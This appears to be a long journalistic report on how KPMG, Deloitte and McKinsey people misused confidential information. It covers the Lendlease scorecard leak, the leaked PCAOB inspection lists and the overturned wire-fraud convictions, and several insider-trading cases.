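Allens was by then investigating again, with new evidence and a wider scope. In July its lawyers searched Lawry's phone and found a photograph of the scorecard. They also found evidence that Hoggett had kept client information from the Lendlease audit in a locker at KPMG's Sydney office. The whistleblower had alleged this, and Hoggett had denied it. The new chief executive, John Sams, told the committee that KPMG accepted the allegation as substantiated, according to *KPMG discloses new evidence to regulators regarding whistleblower allegations* (Brownlee, 2026). The partnership then expelled Hoggett, who had already announced her retirement. *‘Naughtiest kid in the class’* (Santhebennur, 2026)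 reports that she called the expulsion "unprecedented" and that the committee asked why the firm had treated its former partners so differently.

The same law firm, Allens, had investigated the same people seven months earlier and substantiated nothing. Ethisphere says this was because Allens took senior partners' denials at face value. Searching a phone and a locker is a much better test of a denial than asking again. Allens could reasonably answer that its client sets the scope of an investigation and that the scope had changed, but that is also a reason for outsiders to be wary of investigations that a firm commissions into itself. Neilson (2026) reports in *‘Give up investigations’* that at a hearing in August one senator questioned whether anyone could accept such reports as credible in future.

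### What remains alleged

KPMG admits that a partner showed Lendlease's papers to the Westpac team, that someone made the improper remark, and that staff shared other client information internally. It also accepts that Hoggett kept Lendlease papers in a locker. It has not admitted that any of this helped it win work.

The whistleblower alleges that KPMG also used the Lendlease papers when pursuing the audit of Dexus, another property company. The Department of Finance's briefing lists Telstra, the telecommunications company, and Macquarie Bank among the firms that the allegations involve. KPMG has told the clients affected by the third incident but did not name them in its statement of 29 May, so they may or may not be the same companies.

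O'Neill told the August hearing that sharing such documents "seems to have been a normalised behaviour". The incidents make that more plausible, because seven people attended the October meeting and the complaint came from someone who left the firm months later, but a few incidents in one firm's audit business don't establish it. ASIC had opened a formal investigation into three KPMG partners by 15 June, according to The Straits Times' *Lendlease to change auditor as regulator probes KPMG Australia* (2026). ASIC can compel evidence that a law firm hired by KPMG cannot.

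### Whether the papers gave KPMG an advantage

KPMG told Lendlease that the documents had "low sensitivity" and had given KPMG "zero competitive advantage". Allens agreed in December 2025. Lawry repeated the argument to the committee, saying that the scorecard was of no particular relevance to her and that nobody used it in the tender. She said that she had not known it was confidential, and that companies generally share scorecards with bidders.

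This argument has some merit. Each board sets its own criteria, and Lendlease's opinion of a rival's property team is very unlikely to have decided who audits a bank. The committee has published no bid document that draws on the scorecard. KPMG's win doesn't show that the papers helped, since the firm might have won without them.

But someone thought the scorecard was worth bringing to a meeting about the bid, and a photograph of it was on the phone of the partner leading that bid. Lawry said she could not remember whether she had taken the picture or received it. Allens did not have the photograph when it concluded that KPMG had gained nothing. If Lendlease had given the scorecard to bidders, that would explain how EY saw its own marks, but not why KPMG should have seen them.

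An advantage of this kind is also nearly impossible to prove. A bid team that knows a rival's weak spot may stress its own strength there without writing down why. The people best placed to know whether the scorecard helped also stood to lose their jobs if it had. EY and PwC could not have complained, because they didn't know that KPMG had seen their ratings, and Westpac saw only the finished proposal.

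Under the accountants' code, a breach doesn't depend on anyone profiting. Senator Paul Scarr made the same point to Lawry, saying that a burglar who steals a jewellery box and finds 50 cents inside is still a burglar. Lawry accepted that she had not met her own standards but denied an "egregious breach".

KPMG had audited Lendlease for 68 years, according to Allora News' *Lendlease loses trust in KPMG as Senate hearing exposes fallout*. Lendlease's chairman, John Gillham, told the committee that a few very senior people at KPMG had gravely misused their access, which he called a "fundamental breach of trust". He also said the firm had thousands of good people. Westpac demanded Lawry's removal, and she left KPMG in July.

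Lendlease also had trouble finding out what had happened. It asked KPMG for copies of all the internal and external investigations, but KPMG refused, claiming legal professional privilege (Brownlee, 2026, *Lendlease criticises KPMG response to misconduct matter as 'piecemeal and sporadic'*). Lendlease therefore could not read the finding that KPMG had probably broken its contract. Scarr argued that Lendlease would never have heard of the matter without the whistleblower and O'Neill's speech.

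The committee got more from KPMG than Lendlease did. KPMG gave it the lawyers' documents on 22 June while maintaining that they were privileged. On 10 August, after giving KPMG every opportunity to publish the documents itself, the committee published six of them, citing "compelling public interest". It reasoned that KPMG had relied on these investigations to tell the public that it had looked into the matter thoroughly, so the public should be able to see how thorough they were. The committees were never able to publish PwC International's Linklaters report.

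### The reviews

In June 2026 the Department of Finance appointed Ian Watt, a former senior public servant, to review KPMG. His terms of reference, set out in the department's *Independent review of KPMG* (2026), cover the firm's culture and governance, its handling of the complaint, its plans to improve and its suitability for government work. They do not include establishing who used which client's papers, so his report is much better evidence about how KPMG handled the complaint than about the leak.

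The department published Watt's report on 22 October. He found KPMG's response "misguided, fragmented, prolonged" and lacking a clear owner at critical points, according to The Straits Times' *Review finds KPMG Australia mishandled whistleblower claims, pause on government work extended* (2026). The firm had treated the complaint mainly as an "employment matter". It focused on legal and organisational risks and gave too little attention to whether the allegations might be true.

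Watt also found that KPMG had identified the underlying problems by 2020, including putting financial returns first, a reluctance to challenge senior people and barriers to reporting misconduct. He found little evidence that it had adequately dealt with them. This makes it harder to blame everything on a handful of audit partners, though many large firms that never leaked anything probably have cultural weaknesses too.

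Watt recommended that the government independently verify that the reforms were "changing behaviour in practice" before accepting new bids from KPMG. He did not think that it should treat the firm as permanently unsuitable.

KPMG commissioned two reviews. The Andrews Group examined how the firm had handled the whistleblower and made six recommendations in September. Principia Advisory, a consultancy on ethical culture, examined the whistleblowing system and the culture around it, and reported 26 findings and 14 recommendations in October. A third review, by the accountants' professional body, Chartered Accountants Australia and New Zealand, covered how KPMG stores and handles confidential client information, among other things. KPMG Australia's *Updated Action Plan* (2026) lists all three reviews and records that the firm accepted every recommendation. KPMG also accepted Watt's recommendations.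 PwC accepted the recommendations of its own review too, so acceptance is weak evidence that anything will change. Independent verification, which Watt asked for, would be stronger evidence.

### What the leak cost

Lendlease decided in June to replace KPMG, but KPMG still had to finish the 2026 audit in August, under a new lead partner with no connection to the affair. Gillham expected that KPMG would probably do the next half-year's work too, because changing auditors at short notice would hurt Lendlease's investors. He said the matter had already caused disruption and extra cost. Leaving was much easier for Macquarie, which dropped KPMG in August from an audit that had not yet started.

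The federal government was also a large client, accounting for A$207.1 million, or 9.5 per cent, of KPMG's revenue in the 2026 financial year. On 15 June KPMG agreed not to bid for new federal work until Watt had delivered his report, due by the end of September. When his deadline slipped, the Department of Finance extended the pause to 31 October, according to its *Update on Procurement of Goods and Services from KPMG* (2026). After he reported, the department extended it again, to February 2027. KPMG agreed to the pause, though newspapers often call it a ban, as they did with PwC. Agencies can still expand their existing contracts with the firm, according to HeadTopics' *KPMG cuts 230 jobs in consulting division amid whistleblower scandal fallout*.

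In July KPMG signed a similar undertaking with the state of Victoria. It promised to stop bidding for new work, to withdraw from most current tenders and to keep people involved in the leak off the state's projects. The undertaking made exceptions for urgent work and for skills that only KPMG could offer.

KPMG's consultants lost more jobs than its auditors, although the leak was in the audit business. The firm cut about 360 staff and 27 partners in August, mostly in consulting, and later announced another 230 job cuts and the departure of about 20 partners. Moving an audit contract to another firm takes years, while a ministry can hire a different consultant for its next project. But the scandal doesn't explain all the cuts. KPMG's consulting revenue had fallen by nearly a third in three years, according to Cueto (2026) in *KPMG Australia cuts 387 jobs as scandal collapses consulting revenue*,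 and for most of that time the public knew nothing about the Lendlease papers.

The Big Four were already losing federal work before KPMG stopped bidding for government contracts. New federal contracts awarded to them fell 45 per cent, from A$637 million in 2024 to A$348 million in 2025, according to a Reuters count reported by People Matters. The KPMG leak cannot have caused this, because O'Neill's speech came in 2026. People Matters attributes the fall to government caution after earlier scandals, and PwC's pause in federal bidding, which covered part of both years, presumably contributed. The totals don't show how much of the fall came from these causes and how much from a general decision to spend less on consultants.

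In November ASIC reported suspected misconduct at the Big Four, including sharing audit clients' information during a tender, and the government was considering whether to break up the firms, according to The Straits Times' *Australian regulator finds more suspected audit misconduct at Big Four firms* (2026).

### What counts as a business need

KPMG's risk manual drew on the international accountants' code and included a policy, numbered 5.3.1, that defined confidential information and the authorised purposes for using it. The National Archives of Australia's *FOI 254 documents redacted* (2026) includes KPMG's description of that policy. Allens thought that showing the scorecard to the Westpac team had probably breached the firm's confidentiality policy.

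The rule was apparently not clear enough about sharing inside the firm. In its *KPMG Action Plan* (2026), published on 23 June, KPMG Australia promised clearer guidance on when staff may share information internally, including a more precise explanation of what counts as a legitimate "business need". It launched a new confidentiality policy in September.

The phrase is risky because it doesn't specify whose business need counts. An auditor checking Lendlease's accounts needs its board papers to do the job Lendlease hired KPMG to do. A partner preparing a bid for Westpac also has a business need in the ordinary sense, because KPMG wants to win the work. The accountants' code already excludes the partner's kind of need, and so would a definition that tied the need to the client's own engagement.

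A definition of business need would not resolve every case. Suppose the Lendlease team asks a KPMG property valuer, who also advises a rival developer, whether a building is worth the amount stated in the accounts. The valuer needs some of Lendlease's information to answer, and the answer helps Lendlease, but he will still know that information the next time he advises the rival. The firm would also have to limit which papers he sees or choose a different valuer.

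KPMG also promised stronger ethical walls around bids for audits, more training, and a formal statement from every partner and director that they have met their confidentiality obligations, listing any exceptions. The walls look more useful than the statements. A wall that kept the Westpac team out of Lendlease's files might have stopped an honest partner from opening the wrong document, but it would have done less against a colleague with proper access who brought the document to a meeting. The statements depend on people recognising and admitting a breach. Hoggett denied keeping papers in her locker. Lawry told the committee that she had not realised the scorecard was confidential, and a partner who believes a document is not confidential can sign the statement in good faith.

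## KPMG in the United States and the regulator's inspection lists

In 2015, 2016 and 2017, KPMG's American firm learned in advance which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. The lists came from three people on the PCAOB's inspections staff. Two of them moved to KPMG, and the third was looking for a job there when he passed on the last list. In 2016 KPMG staff used a list to improve the files of bank audits that the firm had already signed.

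The secrets in the Australian cases belonged to a government and a client, whereas the inspection lists belonged to KPMG's own overseer.

The fullest account is *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. KPMG admitted the facts in the order, but the findings do not bind anyone else. David Middendorf, a senior KPMG partner, and Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspector, fought the charges against them, and the courts have since thrown out every criminal conviction in the case.

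### How inspections work

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to oversee the auditors of public companies. Every year the PCAOB selects some of KPMG's audits through a confidential analysis, and only then tells the firm which ones it has chosen. Inspectors examine the work papers, which record what the auditors tested and concluded, and question the audit team. The PCAOB reports after finishing the year's inspections and makes only part of the report public.

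Inspectors examine a sample of a firm's audits. In the 2013 round, they found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits they examined. A firm that knows which audits they will choose can assign its best people to those, and the results will then mostly reflect how well it prepares for inspections. Knowing which audits they will skip is useful for the same reason. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Cynthia Holder, CPA, Jeffrey Wada, CPA, David Middendorf* (2018), a KPMG partner told a colleague in August 2015 that four clients had only a "very remote chance" of an inspection.

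How much a firm can do with the inspection list depends on when the firm gets it. Auditors must finish their testing before they issue an opinion, but professional standards gave them up to 45 days after that to assemble the final file. KPMG locked its files at the end of the 45 days, so staff who learned of an inspection before then could still edit the papers. After the lock, they could do little more than practice their answers to the inspectors.

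KPMG badly needed better inspection results. The 23 deficient audits were 46 per cent of those inspected, up from 34 per cent the year before, and the SEC's accounting staff had been highly critical.

### Three inspectors who changed sides, or tried to

Brian Sweet was an associate director at the PCAOB, on the team that inspected KPMG. KPMG hired him as a partner in the group that dealt with PCAOB inspections. Before leaving the PCAOB in April 2015, he copied confidential files from an internal database to his office computer. On his last day, he moved everything on that computer to a personal hard drive, and he also took paper documents. The files included the list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year (46, according to the SEC), the subjects inspectors would focus on, and the criteria for choosing audits.

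Sweet testified that at lunch on his first day at KPMG, Middendorf, who oversaw audit quality, asked him whether the PCAOB would inspect a particular bank client. Sweet indicated that it would. The next day, by his account, Middendorf told him to be "completely loyal to KPMG and KPMG only". A few days later Thomas Whittle, Sweet's direct boss, asked for the PCAOB's inspection list. Sweet sent it, and Whittle forwarded it to Middendorf with the comment "Obviously, very sensitive. We will not be broadcasting this." At that point the PCAOB had told KPMG about fewer than half of the audits on the list.

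Cynthia Holder, a friend of Sweet's, was still an inspections leader at the PCAOB and wanted to join him at KPMG. On 11 May 2015 Sweet told her that he would hand-deliver her résumé to Whittle. The next day he asked her for a confidential document containing his old comments on KPMG's audits, and she sent it from her personal email account. About two weeks later she told the PCAOB's ethics staff that she was withdrawing from work related to KPMG because she was seeking a job there, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Cynthia Holder, CPA* (2019). On 17 June she leaked to Sweet that the PCAOB had cancelled one of its planned KPMG inspections and would not replace it. KPMG offered her a job in July.

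Wada had inspected KPMG before the PCAOB assigned him to another firm. In March 2016 he missed a promotion and told a colleague that the PCAOB had "screwed" him. On 28 March he phoned Holder, by then at KPMG, and read her the names of 13 KPMG clients whose audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. (The SEC put the number at 12 in its original charges.) Eleven were banks or other financial companies, and Wada apparently thought the other two were as well. Holder's work at KPMG included advising on bank audits.

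In January 2017 Wada gave Holder a preliminary list of the KPMG audits to be inspected that year. On 10 January he sent her his résumé and wrote, "I am now trying to sell myself to KPMG." The SEC alleged that he texted her on 2 February that he had "the grocery list", and that he called the next day to read out 47 stock ticker symbols. Holder understood these to be the final list. Wada also passed on the names of KPMG partners whom the PCAOB had rated poorly.

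The PCAOB required its staff to certify that they were complying with its ethics code, which barred them from disclosing confidential information even after they left. But Sweet still left with a full hard drive. Holder had withdrawn from KPMG work but still told Sweet about the cancelled inspection. The SEC alleged that Wada could still open the database of KPMG inspections after moving to the team for a different firm. To open it, he had to go past a warning that misuse could bring criminal penalties.

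Wada's first leak also shows that the prospect of a job isn't the only motive. The SEC tied his 2017 leaks to his job search, but said he was angry about a promotion when he leaked in 2016. A waiting period before inspectors can join the firms they inspect would have done little to prevent the 2016 leak, although it might have made Sweet's 2015 list useless by the time he joined KPMG.

KPMG had a legitimate reason to hire a former inspector, who would know which mistakes auditors commonly make. But Sweet also gave the firm confidential PCAOB information, and it pressed him for more. In April 2015, KPMG had hired an outside consultant to predict the PCAOB's 2016 selections. A firm can fairly make such predictions from public information and its own inspection history. Sweet recalls that Middendorf and Whittle then told him to share everything he knew with the consultant. He gave the consultant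 confidential details of the selection process.

### What KPMG did with the lists

The 2015 list came too late for anyone to edit most of the files, because KPMG had already locked all but two. No one appears to have changed work papers that year. But Whittle had Sweet explain to certain partners why the PCAOB had picked their audits, so that they could prepare better answers. KPMG's training materials stressed the "best first answer" to an inspector's question, and its national office thought good answers made a significant difference to inspection results.

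Wada's 2016 list reached KPMG while the audit files were still open. Some weeks earlier, SEC staff had told Middendorf and other KPMG leaders of their serious concerns about the firm's audits. The firm had been promoting a programme in which its national office monitored how audit teams tested banks' allowances for loan losses, an area where inspectors had often criticised KPMG's work. The allowance is a bank's estimate of how much of its lending will not be repaid, so it directly affects reported profit.

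Seven of the banks on Wada's list were in that programme. Middendorf, Whittle and a third partner, David Britt, agreed that Sweet and others should go through those seven files again. Over the next few weeks the reviewers, including Holder, suggested changes, and the audit teams decided which to make. Middendorf and Whittle told those who knew about the list to keep it secret.

Britt emailed the partners in charge of all 35 bank audits in the programme to ask for the papers, saying the national office was gathering information to wrap up the programme. The SEC's *In the Matter of David Britt, CPA* (2021) calls this a false explanation meant to hide the purpose of the review. Britt also asked a former subordinate to do a "stealth" review of one client's papers.

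KPMG's results improved a great deal. The PCAOB's 2016 inspections produced no comments on the general allowance for loan losses, and inspectors said two of the audits Sweet had reviewed were unusually good. Whittle worried that, without another list, deficiencies would return the following year and be hard to explain.

After the scheme came out, the PCAOB inspected ten other KPMG bank audits to replace those the firm had known about in advance. Six had deficiencies in the work on loan losses. The first set of results had made KPMG's work on bank loans look much better than it was. The difference between the two sets doesn't show precisely how much the list helped KPMG, because the banks were different and inspectors who knew about the cheating may have looked harder.

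The 2017 list was potentially more useful because the audits were still under way. Middendorf called it "information that's too good not to use", according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Thomas Whittle, CPA* (2021). After seeing the preliminary list in January, he and Whittle had already assigned extra help to two of the audits on it, including one for which Middendorf was the quality reviewer. Extra attention can improve an unfinished audit, which may benefit the company's shareholders. But KPMG chose which audits to help based on which ones the inspectors planned to review, and a company with shakier accounts might have needed the help more.

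### The pitch to a Spanish bank

Sweet's files also contained confidential information about other firms. In April 2016 a KPMG partner was preparing a pitch for the audit of a Spanish bank, which European rules required to change auditors. KPMG had made winning this audit a global priority after recently failing to win those of several other large banks. Sweet sent the partner PCAOB comment forms from the inspection of another Spanish bank's audit and wrote, "I hope this helps!" The forms described how the auditor had failed to test that bank's allowance for loan losses properly.

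The partner therefore had a regulator's private criticism of a competitor's work in the same country and industry as the client he was pursuing. KPMG's bidding team in Australia later saw comments on rivals in Lendlease's scorecard, but those were about property, and the comment forms would have been much more relevant to a bank. The SEC found that the partner had tried to use the forms to win business, but did not find that he succeeded.

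This use of the information was unrelated to passing inspections. Once Sweet's files were on a KPMG computer, he could send them to any colleague who could use them.

### How the scheme came to light

In February 2017, about 21 months after Sweet started at KPMG, Whittle told him to warn certain partners that their audits were on the new list, and to be careful how he did it. What Sweet told one of those partners made her suspect that the firm had obtained confidential PCAOB information. Her concerns reached KPMG's lawyers, and the firm reported the matter to the PCAOB and began an investigation.

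Scott Marcello, who ran KPMG's audit business, could have ended the scheme much earlier. Middendorf's department reported to him, according to Radical Compliance's *Ex-KPMG Boss Fined on Insider Tip Scandal*. The PCAOB (2022) found that a subordinate told him in early 2016 that KPMG staff had obtained highly confidential inspection information, and that he understood it had come from inside the PCAOB. He took no appropriate action. When he heard about it again in 2017, he went to the firm's lawyers only after two audit partners told him they would go if he didn't, according to Mondaq's *The PCAOB Brings First Failure-to-Supervise Case*.

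Sweet and Holder tried to protect Wada. They agreed to tell KPMG's lawyers that Holder had received the list of stock symbols in the post, with no return address. According to the SEC's 2018 charges, Sweet typed up a page of symbols to support the story and gave it to the lawyers after they interviewed him. Holder deleted some of her texts with Wada before handing over her phone.

KPMG handled the 2017 report better than KPMG Australia handled its whistleblower in 2024. It told the regulator, and within about two months Marcello, Middendorf, Whittle, Britt, Sweet and Holder were no longer at the firm. But the 2017 report came from partners and described something KPMG's lawyers could check with a phone and a few interviews. The firm also had good reason to expect the PCAOB would find out anyway once several partners knew.

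### Fines and bans

In June 2019 KPMG agreed to pay the SEC a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on the firm's internal training exams. According to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019), KPMG auditors at all levels, including partners in charge of audits, had shared exam answers. Some had also changed a number in the exam's web link to lower the pass mark, and passed with fewer than 25 per cent of answers correct. The SEC had ordered some of the training after an earlier failed audit.

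The SEC did not divide the $50 million penalty between the lists and the exams, so the amount attributable to the leak alone is unknown. The settlement also required KPMG to review its ethics controls and hire an independent consultant to check the work. By then KPMG had shortened the deadline for locking audit files from 45 days after issuing the audit report to two business days. The shorter deadline makes a leaked list less useful even if the leaker is never caught, but it doesn't help when a list arrives during the audit.

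Sweet settled with the SEC in January 2018, when the charges became public, according to the SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018). Holder settled in November 2019, and Whittle and Britt in July 2021. The SEC barred all four from practising before it as accountants, which in effect keeps them from auditing public companies.

In April 2022, six years after Marcello first heard about the leak, the PCAOB fined him $100,000 and censured him for failing to supervise his staff. He neither admitted nor denied its findings. The PCAOB had never punished anyone for that failure before, and the fine was the largest it had imposed on an individual in a settled case. In its order, quoted in POGO's *Financial Regulator Flexes Its Weakness*, the PCAOB also said that he had contributed to a culture in which staff thought inspection results mattered more than audit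 quality.

The SEC never decided its own case against Middendorf and Wada because of a lapse in its ethical wall. The SEC both prosecutes and judges such cases, so its enforcement staff are not supposed to see the memos in which other staff advise the commissioners on how to rule. But the SEC had not set up certain databases to keep enforcement staff out (Cosgrove, 2023), and administrative staff from the enforcement side had opened some of the memos. An internal review found no evidence that this had harmed anyone, but in June 2023 the SEC dropped the pending cases that the review had connected with the lapse, including this one. The SEC took no view on whether the allegations were true, and it left the settled orders against the others in place (*In re Pending Administrative Proceedings*, 2023).

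### The criminal cases

Federal prosecutors charged all six in January 2018. Sweet, Holder, Whittle and Britt pleaded guilty. Middendorf and Wada went to trial in New York in February 2019. After four weeks, the jury convicted them of wire fraud and conspiracy to commit wire fraud, but acquitted them of conspiracy to defraud the SEC. Judge Paul Oetken sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, but both remained free on bail while they appealed.

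None of those convictions stands today. In a July 2023 *Motion Information Statement*, prosecutors asked the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit to send the case back so that they could drop it. The court agreed in December, according to King & Spalding, and the government then dismissed the indictments against Middendorf and Wada. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports that Oetken vacated Holder's guilty plea in March 2024, and that Sweet, Whittle and Britt had obtained the same relief. Holder had already served eight months in prison.

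### Whether a secret list is property

The convictions were overturned because of the word "property" in the wire fraud law. The law forbids using phone calls, emails and the like in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. Lying to a regulator to get something else may be wrong, and may break another law, but it isn't wire fraud. Prosecutors therefore had to show that the PCAOB's plans were its property.

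The prosecutors had a good precedent in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), where the Supreme Court held that a newspaper's confidential business information was property, even though it was intangible. Before the trial, Judge Oetken accepted that the inspection lists were also "something of value", because the PCAOB had spent time and resources making them.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, agreed with this reasoning in another case. David Blaszczak and others had obtained confidential plans for how much Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, would pay for certain treatments, and investors could trade on this information. In its first ruling in *United States v. Blaszczak*, in 2019, the court held that confidential government information may be property. It reasoned that the agency running Medicare had paid to produce the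 information and keep it secret, and that leaks interfered with how the agency used its limited resources. The PCAOB could have made the same argument, since it had to inspect ten more banks.

The defendants relied on *Cleveland v. United States* (2000), in which the Supreme Court held that a state's power to grant gambling licences was not property. A state that grants a licence is regulating, not selling something it owns. Middendorf and Wada argued that choosing which audits to inspect was also regulation.

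While their appeal was pending, the Supreme Court decided *Kelly v. United States* (2020). Officials had closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge to punish a local mayor, and had lied about the reason. The Court ruled that by controlling the lanes the officials had exercised regulatory power, not taken property. The scheme had also used public employees' paid time, but the Court considered that a side effect rather than the officials' aim.

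The Justice Department then changed its position on Blaszczak, arguing that government information typically has to have economic value in the government's hands to count as property, according to Akin Gump's *Blaszczak II*. At the department's request, the Supreme Court set aside the 2019 ruling and told the appeals court to reconsider the case. In December 2022, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reached the opposite result by two votes to one in *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022). Judge Kearse, who had dissented in 2019, wrote for the majority. One of the judges who had outvoted her had retired, and his replacement sided with her, according to BakerHostetler's *Second Circuit Vacates Insider Trading Convictions*.

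NACDL, a group of defence lawyers, had warned the court about the 2019 ruling in its *United States v. Blaszczak* brief. It argued that if an agency can turn information into property by marking it confidential, fraud law would work like an official-secrets act. An official who tells a reporter about a bad plan could then face a fraud charge. This is a strong argument, because the wire fraud law contains no exception for leaks in the public interest.

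On the other side, the PCAOB lost something that it had paid for and could no longer use, and KPMG got something it valued highly. It seems strange that this could be fraud if the list had belonged to a newspaper but not if it belonged to a regulator. The difference is that a newspaper makes money from its secrets, while the PCAOB used its list only to inspect audits. Prosecutors conceded this in the KPMG case, telling the Second Circuit that the information had value only in the exercise of regulatory power and that the cost of making the lists was not what the defendants were after.

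The government had already conceded the main question before the 2022 ruling, and the court gave weight to its view, so the question was not fully contested. A later government could argue for something closer to the 2019 position, but it would have to show that *Kelly* doesn't rule it out. *Carpenter* still protects private companies. An auditor who lies to obtain a client's trade secrets could therefore face a wire fraud charge, but an inspector who gives away the date of a surprise inspection probably couldn't.

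One of the charges, conspiracy to defraud the SEC by obstructing its work, did not depend on property. It fits the leak rather well, but the jury acquitted Middendorf and Wada of it. Holder had pleaded guilty to it, and the *Blaszczak* ruling did not affect her plea. Oetken vacated the plea anyway because he did not think she should end up worse off than her co-defendants simply for having pleaded guilty.

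### What the trial proved

The jury found beyond reasonable doubt that Middendorf and Wada had taken part in a scheme to obtain the lists. The prosecutors' later concession was about whether the lists were property, not whether anyone had leaked them. KPMG's admissions to the SEC do not depend on the verdict. None of the six is a convicted criminal, but the courts did not find that the leak hadn't happened.

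However, the verdict never went through a full appeal, because the appeals court didn't need to answer Middendorf and Wada's other arguments once the government gave in. Some details also have weaker evidence than others. Whittle's email about the "complete list" is in writing, but the demand for loyalty to KPMG comes from Sweet, who had admitted his own part and had reason to stress the pressure on him. The jury gave no reasons for the acquittal, so nobody can tell whether jurors doubted the facts or thought they didn't fit the charge.

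The charges were about obtaining and using the lists, so the trial did not have to settle whether the audits of the seven banks were adequate. The changes to the files might have hidden poor work or properly recorded work the auditors had already done. The SEC found that the changes reduced the chance of criticism, which would be true in either case. It did not find that any of the banks had misstated its loan losses or that investors had lost money.

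We also can't tell from the case how many other inspectors have told a future employer something useful. Wada was assigned to inspect a different firm when he made his calls, and the investigation traced the information that reached KPMG. It began because Sweet's warning made one partner suspicious. If he had only told her to take extra care with the loan losses that year, she might have thought it was ordinary advice from the national office.

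## Individuals who leaked for money or for a cause

The PwC and KPMG partners who passed on secrets were mostly trying to win business or better inspection results for their firms. Scott London, Thomas Flanagan, Puneet Dikshit and Charles Littlejohn acted on their own, and their firms gained nothing. London, Flanagan and Dikshit were partners who used clients' secrets to trade shares or help someone else trade them. Littlejohn was a contractor who gave tax returns to journalists because he thought the public should see them.

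All four pleaded guilty in American federal courts, so each admitted the core of the case against him. Some of the details come from civil complaints or from witnesses, and no jury tested them.

### An audit partner's phone calls

London ran KPMG's audit practice in the Pacific Southwest. He led the audits of the supplement seller Herbalife and the shoe seller Skechers, so he saw their results before investors did. In 2005 he met a jeweller named Bryan Shaw at a country club, and they became close friends. Shaw's business later ran into trouble, and in October 2010 London began giving him tips. London said he did it to help Shaw.

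The SEC's *Complaint* against the two men lists each trade. They usually spoke by phone shortly before a client announced its results. Shaw, who often placed the calls, then bought shares or options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price. The tips didn't always work. In July 2011 Shaw bet that Skechers' shares would fall, but they rose 18.5 per cent.

News of mergers was more valuable. In December 2011 London was in KPMG's Phoenix office on other business when he learned that another company was about to buy RSC Holdings, a KPMG client. He called Shaw, who bought 27,000 shares and made at least $191,000 when the price jumped 58 per cent. London does not appear to have worked on RSC's audit, so the news may have leaked within KPMG before he passed it to Shaw.

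Shaw made about $1.27 million. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Senior Partner At KPMG Who Provided Confidential Client Information*, he said he gave London about $70,000 in cash and luxury items, including a $12,000 Rolex. London risked a 29-year career for this, although he earned far more than Shaw and, his lawyer said, didn't need the money.

In 2012 Shaw told London that his broker, Fidelity, had put a hold on his account. London told him not to worry. He compared insider trading to counting cards in Las Vegas, where a casino that catches you can only ask you to leave, according to the criminal complaint quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-KPMG auditor Scott London is charged* (2013). The SEC began investigating in mid-2012, about 20 months after the first tip. The SEC (2013) thanked the Chicago options exchange and the brokerage industry's own regulator for their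 help.

Phone records showed that the two men had spoken dozens of times before big purchases. Shaw began cooperating in February 2013 and recorded London for the FBI. In one call, London suggested buying in small blocks "so it doesn't draw attention". Agents also photographed him accepting $5,000 outside a Starbucks. KPMG found out in April, when London told the firm he was under investigation, and fired him at once.

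A judge sentenced London to 14 months in prison and fined him $100,000. Shaw got five months (Lipkin, 2014, *Friend Of Ex-KPMG Partner Gets 5 Months For Insider Trading*). KPMG decided that London's conduct meant it was no longer independent of Herbalife and Skechers, so it resigned as their auditor and withdrew three years of audit reports for Herbalife and two for Skechers.

### A vice chairman's hidden accounts

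Flanagan worked at Deloitte for 38 years and became a vice chairman. As the "advisory partner" on several large audits, he dealt with each client's management and attended its audit committee meetings. Clients and colleagues routinely emailed him draft results.

On the evening of 25 September 2007, a colleague sent Flanagan a draft announcement from Walgreens, the pharmacy chain, showing that it had earned 40 cents a share when analysts expected 47. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2010), Flanagan phoned his son Patrick within ten minutes. The next morning Patrick bought put options, which gain value when a share price falls. Flanagan bought his own on 28 September, for $39,148, through a family trust. The shares fell 15 per cent on the announcement, and he made $217,329. Flanagan misused Walgreens' information by trading on it, and he also leaked it to his son.

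Deloitte had detailed rules against this. Staff had to check a list of restricted companies before every trade and report the trade within ten days. Once a year they had to confirm between 30 and 50 statements about their finances and compliance. Flanagan left out several accounts, including some in the names of relatives. Because Deloitte also prepared his tax returns, he gave its tax staff false company names for 13 trades. In October 2007, the same month he sold the Walgreens options, he confirmed that he had read the firm's policy on insider trading. The system relied on people to report themselves, so it worked only for honest partners who forgot a rule.

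The SEC counted nine insider trades, the first in December 2005. It also counted 71 purchases of audit clients' securities since 2003, all of which broke its independence rules whether or not he had inside information. According to the finance magazine CFO, Deloitte found out in August 2008, almost three years after the first insider trade, when federal regulators asked about some of its clients.

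Flanagan settled with the SEC for $1.05 million without admitting or denying its allegations. He later pleaded guilty to securities fraud and admitted profits of about $420,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Deloitte Partner Pleads Guilty to Illegally Profiting $420,000 from Insider Trading* (2012). The judge gave him 21 months in prison and a $100,000 penalty.

Walgreens and two other clients, Allstate and USG, hired lawyers to find out whether they could still rely on Deloitte's audits. All three kept the firm because they concluded that Flanagan had not been directly involved in their audits. But the SEC found in an order, summarised in its *Former Deloitte Partner Sentenced to 21 Months for Insider Trading* (2012), that Deloitte had not been independent of nine audit clients while Flanagan held their securities.

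### A consultant's last-minute bet

Dikshit was one of the McKinsey partners advising Goldman Sachs on buying GreenSky, a lending technology company. He misused confidential information about the deal but, as far as the charges show, did not leak it to anyone.

He started in July 2021 with small purchases of call options, which gain value when a share price rises. In the two days before Goldman announced the deal on 15 September, he sold those and bought about 2,500 options that expired on 17 September and would have been worthless unless the price jumped almost immediately. He made about $450,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Mckinsey Partner Sentenced To 24 Months In Prison For Insider Trading*, a return of roughly 1,944 per cent according to CFO. One of his two accounts was in his wife's name, and he sometimes traded on his work computer, according to Bloomberg's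 *Ex-McKinsey Partner Gets 2 Years for Trading on Goldman Deal*.

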